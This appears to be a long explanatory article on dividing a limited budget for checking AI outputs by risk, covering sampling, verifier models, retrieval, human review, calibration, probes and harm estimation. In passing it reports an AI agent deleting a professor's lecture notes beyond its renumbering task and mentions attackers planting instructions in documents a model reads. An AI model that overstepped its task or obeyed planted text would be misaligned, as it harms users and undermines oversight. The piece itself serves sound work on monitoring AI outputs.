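# Dividing a limited verification budget among AI outputs of differing risk

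## What checking an AI output costs and what it can do

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so an organisation that relies on them checks some of their outputs before anyone acts on them. A check is any procedure that gives evidence of whether an output is right, such as asking the model the same question twice or having a colleague read the answer. Every check uses compute, money or reviewer time, and the total the organisation has available for checks over a period is its verification budget. That budget is rarely enough to check everything thoroughly, so somebody has to decide how much checking each output gets.

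*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper about running language models in production, describes an assistant that receives three requests in one morning. Users ask it to rewrite a meeting note, to give the current return policy of a supplier whose documentation changes often, and to say whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. If the note comes out badly, the user can fix it by hand, but a wrong policy can cost money. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested to Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow this, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure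 the chatbot was accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

Actions can do irreversible damage, and they do not always look dangerous beforehand. In the case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent (a model that can operate software as well as write) also deleted a year of lecture notes, although the request had sounded about as harmless as the meeting note.

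The risk of an output is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is. If one rewritten note in ten is faulty and a faulty note wastes 50 cents of somebody's time, the risk is 5 cents per note. An account action that goes wrong once in 200 times and then does $2,000 of damage has a risk of $10, although the model is far more reliable at it. Using the same check on every output works badly for this mixture. If a person spends three minutes on each of 1,000 outputs a day, the organisation pays for 50 hours of reading, most of it on notes where the review costs more than the fault. Having a cheap model judge whether each output is clear and answers the request works well for the notes, but the text won't show that the supplier changed its policy last week or that the customer never authorised the transfer.

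### Four kinds of check

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Claude Fable 5.2, for the most demanding work, was listed at $8 and $40. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists prices from $0.10 and $0.50 for gpt-6-luna to $10 and $50 for gpt-6-astra. The choice of model alone can therefore change the price of a check by a factor of 80 at Anthropic and 100 at OpenAI. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait for batch processing.

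**Sampling again** needs only the original question. The model answers it several more times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the check returns the most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named the method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had models reason step by step, drew 40 samples per question and took a majority vote over the final answers alone. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, converge on one answer more often than mistaken ones do. The vote needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two rewrites of a meeting note will hardly ever be identical, so someone must first supply a way of telling whether they agree. Agreement also doesn't help against an error the model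 makes every time. If it has learned the supplier's old policy, all forty samples may well repeat it. The price of the tokens is multiplied by the number of samples. For a request of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, forty samples cost about 1.4 cents on Haiku 5.5 and $1.12 on Fable 5.2.

**A verifier** is a model or program that scores an output, or accepts or rejects it. The program can be as simple as an exact comparison with a known answer or a test that runs a piece of code. A verifier model takes in the task, the output and some written criteria, and returns a score. When the model names a single number, many outputs get the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. To address this, they average over the probabilities that the model assigns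 to every point on a 20-point scale, then over repeated scorings and several criteria. Three criteria with sixteen scorings each make 48 scorings to pay for. A single pass over 3,000 tokens with a 200-token verdict costs about 0.04 cents on Haiku 5.5 and 3.2 cents on Fable 5.2. In an experiment in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 3.16 seconds per verdict, roughly ten thousand times as long as an exact comparison. At that rate, judging 2,000 answers one after another would take an hour and three quarters.

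**Comparison with retrieved evidence** checks an output against the web or the organisation's own documents. It returns the passages it finds and, for each claim, a verdict that they support it, contradict it or do not settle it. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens the model then reads. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF is 125,000, so having Fable 5.2 read them costs 2 cents for the page and a dollar for the paper. This is the natural check for the supplier's policy, because the policy is recorded outside the model. But Abbas and colleagues point out that a stale document, a tampered index or a badly matched passage can produce an answer that looks better grounded because it carries a citation.

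In **human review**, a person examines the output and whatever context they are given, then returns a judgement and often a corrected version. They can also do things outside the text, such as ringing the customer to ask whether the instruction was theirs. Review takes minutes of work, plus time in a queue. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* gives a median American wage of $21.53 an hour in May 2025, so three minutes cost about $1.08 before overheads. That is about 34 times the cost of the single Fable 5.2 verdict above and 2,700 times that of the Haiku 5.5 one. Lawyers and doctors cost more. Reviewers also miss errors, and Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that even experts rely too heavily on automated suggestions. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) treats inspection by a person as "strong" verification and uses it as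 the standard for grading the cheap, "weak" kind. This convention works for defining error rates, as long as one remembers that the standard itself contains errors.

### Three uses of a check

An organisation can use the same verifier for quite different jobs, and a good record at one says little about the others.

A verifier can be used to choose among several attempts. *FUSE* (2026) describes best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N responses independently and the verifier's scores decide which one to return. Only the order of the scores matters here. The possible gain is large when a model succeeds sometimes but not always. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts from the whole Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks, which a flawless verifier could have picked out. When every attempt is wrong, choosing can only return the most plausible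 failure. Comparing every pair of attempts also takes more work as their number grows, and 20 attempts require 190 comparisons.

Deciding whether to release a single output is harder than choosing the best of several answers to one question, because the scores must be comparable across questions. Suppose a verifier gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.7 on an easy question, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a hard one. It ranks the right answer first both times, but any threshold low enough to release the right answer to the hard question also releases the wrong answer to the easy one. Kiyani and colleagues allow a third option besides accepting and rejecting, which is to ask for the stronger check.

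To repair a wrong output, a system needs a check that shows where the fault lies. A bare rejection only lets it try again, possibly until the budget runs out. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a more directed method for checking and repairing artificial websites used to train web agents. The method directs follow-up checks to the categories of defect that a problem is most likely to affect, and schedules repairs according to their dependencies. With nearly the same number of tokens as a single verifier model, it raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%. The comparison changed both the coordination of checks and the scheduling of repairs, so their separate contributions are unknown, but a larger token budget does not explain the gain. A repaired output may also contain a new mistake and may need its own check.

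### What happens to 100 outputs

One invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary for release decisions. A system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a check accepts or rejects each one.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts; output goes out | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Check rejects; output stays back | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes the check. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, here 5 of 20, or 25%. A false rejection is a correct output that fails the check, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that fail, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the organisation releases rather than withholds or escalates, here 77%. The selective error rate is the share of released outputs that are wrong, here 5 of 77, or 6.5%, compared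 with 20% if everything were released unchecked. The research literature often calls this rate "risk", which is easy to confuse with risk in the sense of probability times harm. The selective error rate counts all errors equally, so it would be 6.5% whether the five errors were clumsy notes or unauthorised payments.

The false acceptance rate and the selective error rate have different denominators, so the selective error rate can change when a check is moved to another kind of work, even if the false acceptance rate doesn't. If 40 of the 100 outputs in a harder batch are wrong, a check with the same rates of false acceptance and false rejection passes 54 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, and the selective error rate rises from 6.5% to 15.6%. A supplier of verifiers could truthfully advertise the same performance in both cases.

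False rejections also cost money. Abbas and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a request as the cost of the first answer, plus the cost of a retry and of human review, each multiplied by how often it happens, plus the expected damage from failures. If a customer service representative spends three minutes on each of the 23 rejected outputs in the table, the wages come to about $24.76, including $8.61 for outputs that were correct. All 100 verdicts would have cost 4 cents on Haiku 5.5 at the prices above, so the price of the check hardly matters compared with its error rates.

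Many checks return a confidence between 0 and 1 and leave the organisation to set the threshold. A check is calibrated if outputs given confidence *p* are correct a share *p* of the time. If the check in the table gave 0.94 to every output it accepted and 0.35 to every one it rejected, it would be calibrated to within rounding, because 72 of 77 and 8 of 23 were right. A check that gave 0.80 to all 100 outputs would also be calibrated, but it would be worthless for deciding which to release. It would lack what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, which is how often the scores fall near 0 or 1, where a decision is safe without further help.

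### Three ways to spend the budget

Uniform checking gives every output the same check. It needs no estimate of risk, which is a real advantage when such estimates are poor.

Risk-tiered routing sorts outputs into classes by risk and gives each class a different amount of checking. A system might send the meeting note unchecked, compare the policy answer with the supplier's current page before sending it, and require proof of authorisation, and perhaps human review, before carrying out the account action.

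Selective prediction releases only outputs whose confidence passes a threshold and withholds or escalates the rest. Escalating an output means moving it from a cheap check to a more expensive one, which may be review by a person. A cascade is a series of such checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which only undecided outputs go on to the next. A single confidence threshold does not reflect how much harm an error could do, so an account action at 0.95 confidence passes as easily as a meeting note with the same score. An organisation can address this by setting a stricter threshold for the riskier class.

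## Deciding what the budget should achieve

A stricter threshold for account actions means that a person checks more of them, which uses money that could have paid for other checks. To compare such uses of the budget, an organisation needs a common measure. Expected loss, the sum of the risks of all the outputs, can serve as one. The organisation then tries to minimise the expected loss that remains after checking, within its budget.

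A check is worth the loss it prevents. If it removes 60% of a $500 expected loss, it is worth $300, minus any losses from delay and from wrongly rejecting correct outputs. All of these numbers are estimates, and the probability of error and the resulting harm can be hard to estimate accurately.

Learning more about an output prevents a loss only if someone then acts differently. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that consulting a person is worth exactly the average improvement from switching to a better action after hearing their opinion. A review is therefore worth nothing if no opinion the reviewer might give would change the action, however expert the reviewer is.

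Shah and colleagues tested this with an image classifier (an older kind of AI than a language model) and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority vote of the other four as the truth. With a budget for reviewing a fifth of the cases, and all errors counting equally, choosing cases by the expected value of the review gave 16.4 more correct decisions per 100 than no review. Choosing the cases where the radiologist would probably add most to the classifier's prediction gave only 9.2 more, not much better than the 7.6 from choosing at random. Choosing the cases where the classifier was least certain gave 14.4, so most of the gain didn't require a model of the reviewer. They then changed the rewards so that calling a condition present made sense only at a probability above five-sixths. The radiologists knew as much as before,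 but hardly any review could now change a decision, so every way of choosing cases gained almost nothing.

### The allocation rule

With a fixed budget, the organisation should buy checks in order of loss prevented per dollar. Suppose a plan pays for a check that prevents $1.20 of loss per dollar and leaves out one that would prevent $60. Moving one dollar from the first check to the second prevents another $58.80 of loss, so the plan was not the best one. The only plan that can't be improved this way starts with the check that prevents the most loss per dollar and works down until the money runs out. George Dantzig established this result in 1957 for purchases that a buyer can divide into any amounts, according to *0-1 Knapsack problem*, a chapter of a textbook by Martello and Toth.

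The organisation should stop checking outputs before the money runs out if the best remaining check would prevent less than a dollar of loss per dollar spent.

On a hypothetical day with 1,000 outputs, 900 are routine, with 5% wrong and $2 of harm per error. Another 90 are moderate, with 10% wrong and $50 of harm per error. The last ten are severe, with 10% wrong and $5,000 of harm per error. Without any checks, the expected loss is $90 + $450 + $5,000 = $5,540. A model check costs $0.05 per output and removes 60% of the loss. Human review costs $10 per output and removes 90% of the loss that remains after the model check.

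| Purchase | Cost | Loss prevented | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model check on 10 severe outputs | $0.50 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Model check on 90 moderate outputs | $4.50 | $270 | $60 |
| Human review of 10 severe outputs | $100 | $1,800 | $18 |
| Model check on 900 routine outputs | $45 | $54 | $1.20 |
| Human review of 90 moderate outputs | $900 | $162 | $0.18 |

The first four purchases cost $150 and leave $416 of expected loss. The organisation should not make the fifth, even if it has the money, because it would spend $900 to prevent $162.

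Now suppose it spends the same $150 without considering risk. Model checks on all 1,000 outputs cost $50 and leave $2,216. The other $100 buys human review of ten outputs picked at random. On about nine days in ten, those ten include none of the severe outputs, so the reviews prevent only about $20 on average and leave about $2,196. Both plans buy the same number of model checks and human reviews, so the difference of $1,780 a day comes entirely from which ten outputs the person reads.

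The $416 figure depends heavily on how many errors the human reviewer catches, though. Errors that get past a model check may well look right to a person too. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors the model missed on severe outputs, the remaining loss is $1,216, almost three times as much. The order of purchases stays the same, because the review still prevents $10 of loss per dollar spent. Each severe output carries $200 of expected loss after the model check, so a $10 review pays for itself if it catches one in twenty of the remaining errors.

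The model check on routine outputs has a much smaller margin, since it prevents 6 cents of loss per output and costs 5. If it also rejects 10% of the correct outputs, and each false rejection wastes more than about 11 cents of somebody's time, the organisation would do better to release routine outputs unchecked.

### The price of one more dollar

With a budget of $55, the organisation could pay for the model checks on severe and moderate outputs and for five human reviews. One more dollar would go towards a sixth review and prevent $18 of loss. The loss that an extra dollar would prevent is called the shadow price of the budget. It falls to $1.20 once the person has reviewed all ten severe outputs, and to 18 cents once the budget reaches $150. Managers can use the shadow price to argue for more money, because raising the budget from $55 to $105 would prevent another $900 of loss a day. In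 public economics, *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) used a similar cut-off to select public projects.

A shadow price also means the organisation doesn't have to rank every possible check against every other. Each team can multiply the cost of a check by the shadow price and buy the check if it prevents more loss than that. The organisation raises the price if the teams together overspend and lowers it if money is left over.

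In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method to decide how many answers to sample for each question before taking a majority vote. For each question, they chose the number of samples that maximised accuracy minus a penalty per unit of compute, then adjusted the penalty until average compute use matched the budget. Doing this exactly requires knowing beforehand how much more samples would improve accuracy on each question, so they trained a small classifier to predict the right number of samples from features such as the question's length.

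DeepSeek-V3 answered 51.7% of competition mathematics problems correctly when every problem got two samples, and 56.2% when the classifier allocated an average of 1.87. Two samples each is a weak baseline, because two different answers have no majority, and a single sample did just as well (51.8%). But at a larger budget, the classifier also beat random allocation, 57.5% to 53.4%, while using fewer samples. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar gains. All three models are now old, and Zhai and colleagues tested no newer ones.

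The ideal allocation gave one sample each to easy questions and to those the model could hardly ever solve, and spent the rest on the questions in between. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) derives much the same pattern mathematically. Each question worth sampling more than once should get samples until the next one would reduce the estimated error by no more than the shadow price. A question should get only one sample if the model's most common answer to it is wrong, because more votes make that answer more likely to win. These questions are the most likely to produce errors, so ranking outputs by risk and sampling the riskiest most would waste much of the budget. They may still be worth checking another way, such as by comparing the answer with a document.

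### Checks that cannot be divided

A human review can't be bought in fractions, so choosing checks under a budget is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose what to carry when the most valuable things don't all fit in the bag.

Suppose $10 is left in the budget. A $1 check would prevent $30 of loss on one output, and a $10 review would prevent $180 on another. If the organisation ranks purchases by loss prevented per dollar, it buys the check first and then cannot afford the review, which would have prevented more loss. No shadow price leads it to buy only the review. At any price below $18, both purchases look worthwhile, but together they cost $11. Between $18 and $30, only the check does. Hugh Everett described this limitation in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Any solution his pricing method finds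 is a true one, but the method does not always find one.

For a large batch of outputs, the difficulty is minor. Martello and Toth's chapter shows that buying checks in order falls short of the best plan by no more than the value of the first check that doesn't fit. On the invented day, that is at most $180 if the money runs out during the human reviews, and less if it runs out later. With a few expensive checks, such as outside legal opinions that each take a third of the month's budget, buying in order can fall far short of the best plan, so it is worth computing the best combination.

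*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a suitable version of the problem, in which each query gets exactly one of several levels of compute, each with a cost and an expected benefit. Dynamic programming can then find the best combination by solving the problem for small budgets and building up to the full one. Defining levels also helps with checks that only work together. For example, a $1 document search may prevent nothing by itself but allow a $10 review to prevent $100 of loss. An organisation that considers each step separately will never buy the search, but offering "search and review" as a single $11 level solves this problem.

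### Harms that have no price

The calculation so far treats every harm as a sum of money. A business can defend a figure for a mistaken refund, but Abbas and colleagues argue that it often cannot do so for a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data. They also argue that adding a severity score to a sum of money produces a number with no meaningful unit. Their framework, RADE (risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, November 2026), therefore keeps such harms out of the sum and sets a maximum probability for each. A system must stay within these limits before its net value is considered. Net value is the value of the requests it completes correctly minus the expected cost of all requests. That cost includes damage only from harms that have a price.

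Suppose an error in any of the ten severe outputs would disclose someone's medical record, and the organisation tolerates one such error per 1,000 severe outputs. Without checks, 10% of them are wrong. The model check reduces this to 4% and human review to 0.4%, still four times the limit. A specialist who charges $100 per output and catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors would reduce it to 0.04%. If the organisation priced each disclosure at $5,000, the specialist would prevent $180 of expected loss for $1,000, so the allocation rule would not justify the purchase. To meet the limit, the organisation would have to pay the specialist, find another sufficiently good check, or keep the system away from medical records.

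This choice still implies a price. The specialist avoids 0.036 errors a day for $1,000, or almost $28,000 per error. People who set such a limit should know that figure, even if they refuse to put a value on the harm. But the limit prevents anyone from trading away a patient's privacy for savings on meeting notes when the budget gets tight.

The organisation must also specify which outputs the limit covers. Ten severe outputs with a 10% error rate produce one expected error among the day's 1,000 outputs, so the organisation could meet a limit of one disclosure per 1,000 outputs of any kind without checking anything. Abbas and colleagues similarly point out that an average can hide a much higher failure rate for one group of people, so the limits should hold within each affected group. The limits should also be equally strict whether a request earns the operator a little or a lot.

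Net value is value minus cost, rather than the ratio of value to cost that "efficiency" might suggest. Abbas and colleagues prefer the difference partly because a ratio favors systems that do very little at very low cost. In their example, each correct completion is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests correctly at a cost of $0.01 per request, and another completes 90% at $0.10. The cheaper system has the higher ratio (20 versus 9), but the more capable one has the higher net value per request ($0.80 versus $0.19), and an operator would choose the more capable one.

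Their other reason is that the zero point of a value scale is set by convention. If the operator counts only value beyond the 15 cents per request that users could have got from an ordinary search page, the ratios become 5 for the cheap system and 7.5 for the capable one, which reverses their ranking. Both net values fall by 15 cents, so their order stays the same.

In the invented one-day example, model-checking only the ten severe outputs prevents $6,000 of loss per dollar, while the $150 plan prevents about $34 per dollar. But the $150 plan saves almost $2,000 more that day, after subtracting the cost of the checks. An organisation should use loss prevented per dollar to choose its next purchase, and net value to judge the whole plan.

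All of this depends on whose losses count. A passenger who got the same wrong answer as Jake Moffatt but never took Air Canada to a tribunal would have cost the airline nothing in damages. Abbas and colleagues want to count the harm to everyone an error affects. Money that changes hands, as in a mistaken refund, counts only to the extent that it does net damage. Abbas and colleagues also argue that operators should not set the harm estimates and limits alone, because low estimates and loose limits both make a system look better. At a minimum, somebody should publish these numbers with the reasons for them, so that others can dispute them.

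### Errors that a reviewer can repair

A reviewer may recognise an error and still be unable to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, published in September, include this in their ranking of answers for human review:

review value = (*r* × *c* × *h*) / *q*

Here *r* is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily a reviewer could repair it, from 0 to 1, *h* is the impact of the error, and *q* is the cost of the review. The risk of the output is *r* × *h*, so this is the allocation rule with *c* as the share of the loss that a review removes.

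Park and colleagues score repairability by multiplying two numbers, one for whether the evidence shows what needs changing and the other for whether there is a single clear way to change it. A wrong figure scores 1.00 because the reviewer can copy the right one from the table. A claim that overstates its evidence, which they call a scope distortion, scores 0.09 because the reviewer can see the overstatement but not what the claim should have been. With a review cost of 1, such a claim has a review value of 0.16 if it has a 90% chance of being wrong and an impact of 2. A figure with a 50% chance of being wrong and an impact of 1 has a review value of 0.50, so it goes to the reviewer first.

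Their test used 120 facts from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and one of scientific claims. They turned these into 720 answers, half of which contained one of five kinds of deliberate error. If a reviewer could check 20% of the answers, or 144, even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed, or 60.0%. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%, so nearly all the answers reviewed under either method were wrong.

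The two rankings differed in how many wrong answers the reviewer could repair. Park and colleagues counted a wrong answer as repaired only if a fixed rule could recover the right answer from the data. With 144 reviews each, the risk ranking led to about 43 repairs and the review-value ranking to about 102, leaving 88.1% and 71.6% of the wrong answers, respectively.

This is good evidence that two equally accurate queues can differ in usefulness, but weak evidence about the size of the difference in real work. Park and colleagues built the errors into the answers and assumed the repairability scores instead of measuring what reviewers could fix. Both the scores and the repair rules depend on the type of error. All 60 wrong figures counted as repairable and none of the 60 scope distortions did, so a ranking that favours figures was bound to do well. When the researchers added 0.2 to both components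 of every repairability score, the advantage disappeared (88.8% of wrong answers remained, against 88.1% for the risk ranking). It persisted in 84.3% of trials with random changes of up to 0.3.

The review-value ranking also left more of the serious errors for users to find, raising the severity-weighted share of unreviewed errors from 0.549 to 0.668. Wrong conclusions had the highest impact score, 3, but a repairability of only 0.20, so conclusions ranked below figures that were equally likely to be wrong. This trade-off did not appear in a smaller test with 200 answers, where a language model estimated the risk. There, adding repairability and impact to the ranking reduced both the severity-weighted share, from 0.688 to 0.643, and the share of wrong answers remaining after repair, from 0.750 to 0.720.

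Park and colleagues assign no value to stopping a wrong answer that nobody can correct. Yet stopping an unauthorised transfer prevents the entire loss without the reviewer having to work out what the customer wanted instead. An organisation that can withhold outputs should therefore set *c* to the share of the harm that a review would prevent by any means, including withholding the output. That would move many severe errors back up the review queue.

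## Estimating how likely an output is to be wrong and how much harm it would do

Both the allocation rule and the review-value formula require estimates of how likely an output is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. These need separate estimates because evidence of error comes mostly from how the model produced the output, while harm depends on what people and software do with it. For example, a model may be nearly certain about a $50,000 transfer but unsure where to put a comma in a meeting note.

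If an error signal is calibrated, the organisation can multiply it by the harm to get a risk in dollars. If the signal only ranks wrong answers above right ones, the organisation can still use it to choose which output a reviewer reads first when several would do equal harm if wrong. Researchers usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a signal gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

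### Signals of error

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can estimate uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities, taking the lowest one, or measuring the gap between the two most likely candidates. If the model's supplier makes these probabilities available, using them requires no further computation by the model. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that they mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts, and that they depend on the answer's length. A model that is equally likely to write "you have 30 days" or "returns close after 30 days" will appear uncertain, even though it would state the same policy either way.

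The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also makes these probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. In ordinary chat use, the models answered more questions correctly after training, but the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 15.8 percentage points wider. For Llama 3.1 70B the gap grew from 5.7 to 10.9 points, and for the small Gemma 3 4B it grew from 6.2 to 42.1.

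Asking the model how sure it is takes only a few extra tokens. A variant called P(True) shows the model its question and answer again, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This takes one more pass over the text. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model answered every question three times. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above. Its average confidence in those was 98, but only 81% were right. Scores that vary so little also can't be used to rank answers. Fable 5 did better, with 89% right among the answers it rated at 90 or above and 65% among those it rated in the 80s.

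The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence is probably smaller than it looks. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80, but that share fell to about half when Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading. Newer models may not be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst-calibrated model tested, worse than Google's previous generation.

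An easy way to partly reduce a model's overconfidence is to move its answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were on average 18 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Rewording the request is less dependable, although *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

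Measuring agreement among samples requires a full generation for each one. For free text, agreement can be measured with semantic entropy, which uses a second model to check whether two answers imply each other and groups those that do. The score is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the samples. It is zero when all samples agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. It misses errors that the model repeats. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of small models, these made up over 68% of the confident errors.

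A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. To build one, somebody labels a set of answers as right or wrong and trains the classifier to predict those labels from the activations behind the answers. Running the probe then takes almost no compute. But the organisation needs labels from the task in question and access to the activations, which usually means running the model itself.

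No signal is best for every model. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four signals on trivia questions. Semantic entropy ranked first on Qwen2.5-3B, with an AUROC of 0.89, but last on Llama-3.2-3B, with 0.69. Counting the words that samples had in common worked best on Llama, with 0.84. With 200 questions per model, some of the difference in ranking may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to test signals on one's own system.

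### What a better ranking catches

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, July 2026) measured how many errors a reviewer would see if each signal were used to select answers for review. Three models answered about 6,100 questions about company filings that required finding figures and calculating something from them, such as a growth rate. Qwen3-8B got 30% wrong, Llama-3.1-8B 40% and Gemma-2-9B 32%. The "output combination" below is a classifier trained on P(True) and three token-probability scores, using the same labels as the probe.

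| Model | Answers reviewed | Errors caught: P(True) | Errors caught: output combination | Errors caught: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| | 20% | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| | 30% | 50% | 51% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 21% | 22% | 22% |
| | 20% | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| | 30% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| | 20% | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| | 30% | 44% | 53% | 58% |

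Out of 1,000 Qwen3-8B answers, about 301 are wrong. Someone who reviews 200 of the 1,000 would find about 60 errors by choosing answers at random, 111 by choosing them with P(True), and 135 by choosing them with the probe. Even with the probe, about 166 wrong answers would go unreviewed.

The probe's advantage came mainly from answers that were the same in all eight extra samples. Of these, 15–23% were wrong. When a fifth of all answers were reviewed, the probe caught 40% of these consistent errors on Qwen3-8B, while P(True) caught 23%. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer every time to far fewer questions, so it made fewer such errors and the probe was no better overall than the output combination. Agreement among the eight samples ranked Llama's answers better than the probe did (AUROC 0.82 against 0.76), but was much worse than the probe on Qwen3-8B (0.65 against 0.79).

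Probes did not transfer well between these questions and another set of financial questions, in either direction. The AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the signals that needed no access to activations. A probe that Wang fitted to a model with random weights still reached an AUROC of 0.63, presumably because the text itself indicates which questions are hard. A new probe should therefore have to beat simple features such as the question's length. Wang switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and did not test larger models.

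### Estimating the harm

Wang's measure counts every wrong growth rate equally, whether it ends up in a rough draft or leads to a trade. The simplest way to estimate harm is to list task types before the system runs. For the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for example, departments must answer 65 questions about the risks of an automated decision system, including its effects on health and economic interests and how long these would last. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. One level for a whole system is too coarse for an assistant that both tidies notes and changes accounts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead sorts individual actions into twelve classes. Drafting an email for a person counts as fully reversible, blocking a card as partially reversible and notifying a customer as hard to reverse.

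Reversibility matters because undoing an error can stop most of the harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls it the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action. But reversibility is easy to overestimate. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count an action as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or system responsible can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits that someone else had made since.

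Their scheme has five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. An unrecognised action gets R4. Canada's questionnaire has the opposite default, with departments instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For allocating checks, the cautious default is better, because an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than a severe action that nobody examined.

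Software tools often come with labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes and compared them with the classes in their registry. The label-based class differed for 118 of 481 tools and was lower for 33 of them. The registry is not a definitive reference, however. When one of the two researchers rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched it. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an outside observer and who can carry out the recovery, so an organisation should settle such definitions before rating begins.

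Waghmare and Sufi stress that a reversible action can still do severe harm. A bank can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Harm also depends on how many people an error reaches. If a public website states the wrong return policy, the harm is the loss per person times the number of people who act on it. An attacker who can plant instructions in a document the model reads makes an error both more likely and potentially more harmful.

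When an action involves money, the amount gives a quick first estimate of the possible harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes escalating an action if confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set limit. Any one condition is enough, so high confidence doesn't exempt an irreversible or expensive action from review. The drawback is that a person has to approve every email, however trivial, because sending one is irreversible. A $100 limit per action also lets through ten $90 refunds, so the running total needs a limit as well.

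No list can cover everything people ask a chatbot. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which significant harm was possible. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model classifier caught 55%, but such classifiers can take about a million times as much compute. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them along with 99 low-stakes ones, and miss 57, which is too many to set the tier by probe alone. A looser threshold makes sense if a flag only triggers another check that takes little compute. Real conversations may also be harder to classify than the test set, because GPT-4o supplied the labels and the researchers removed ambiguous cases.

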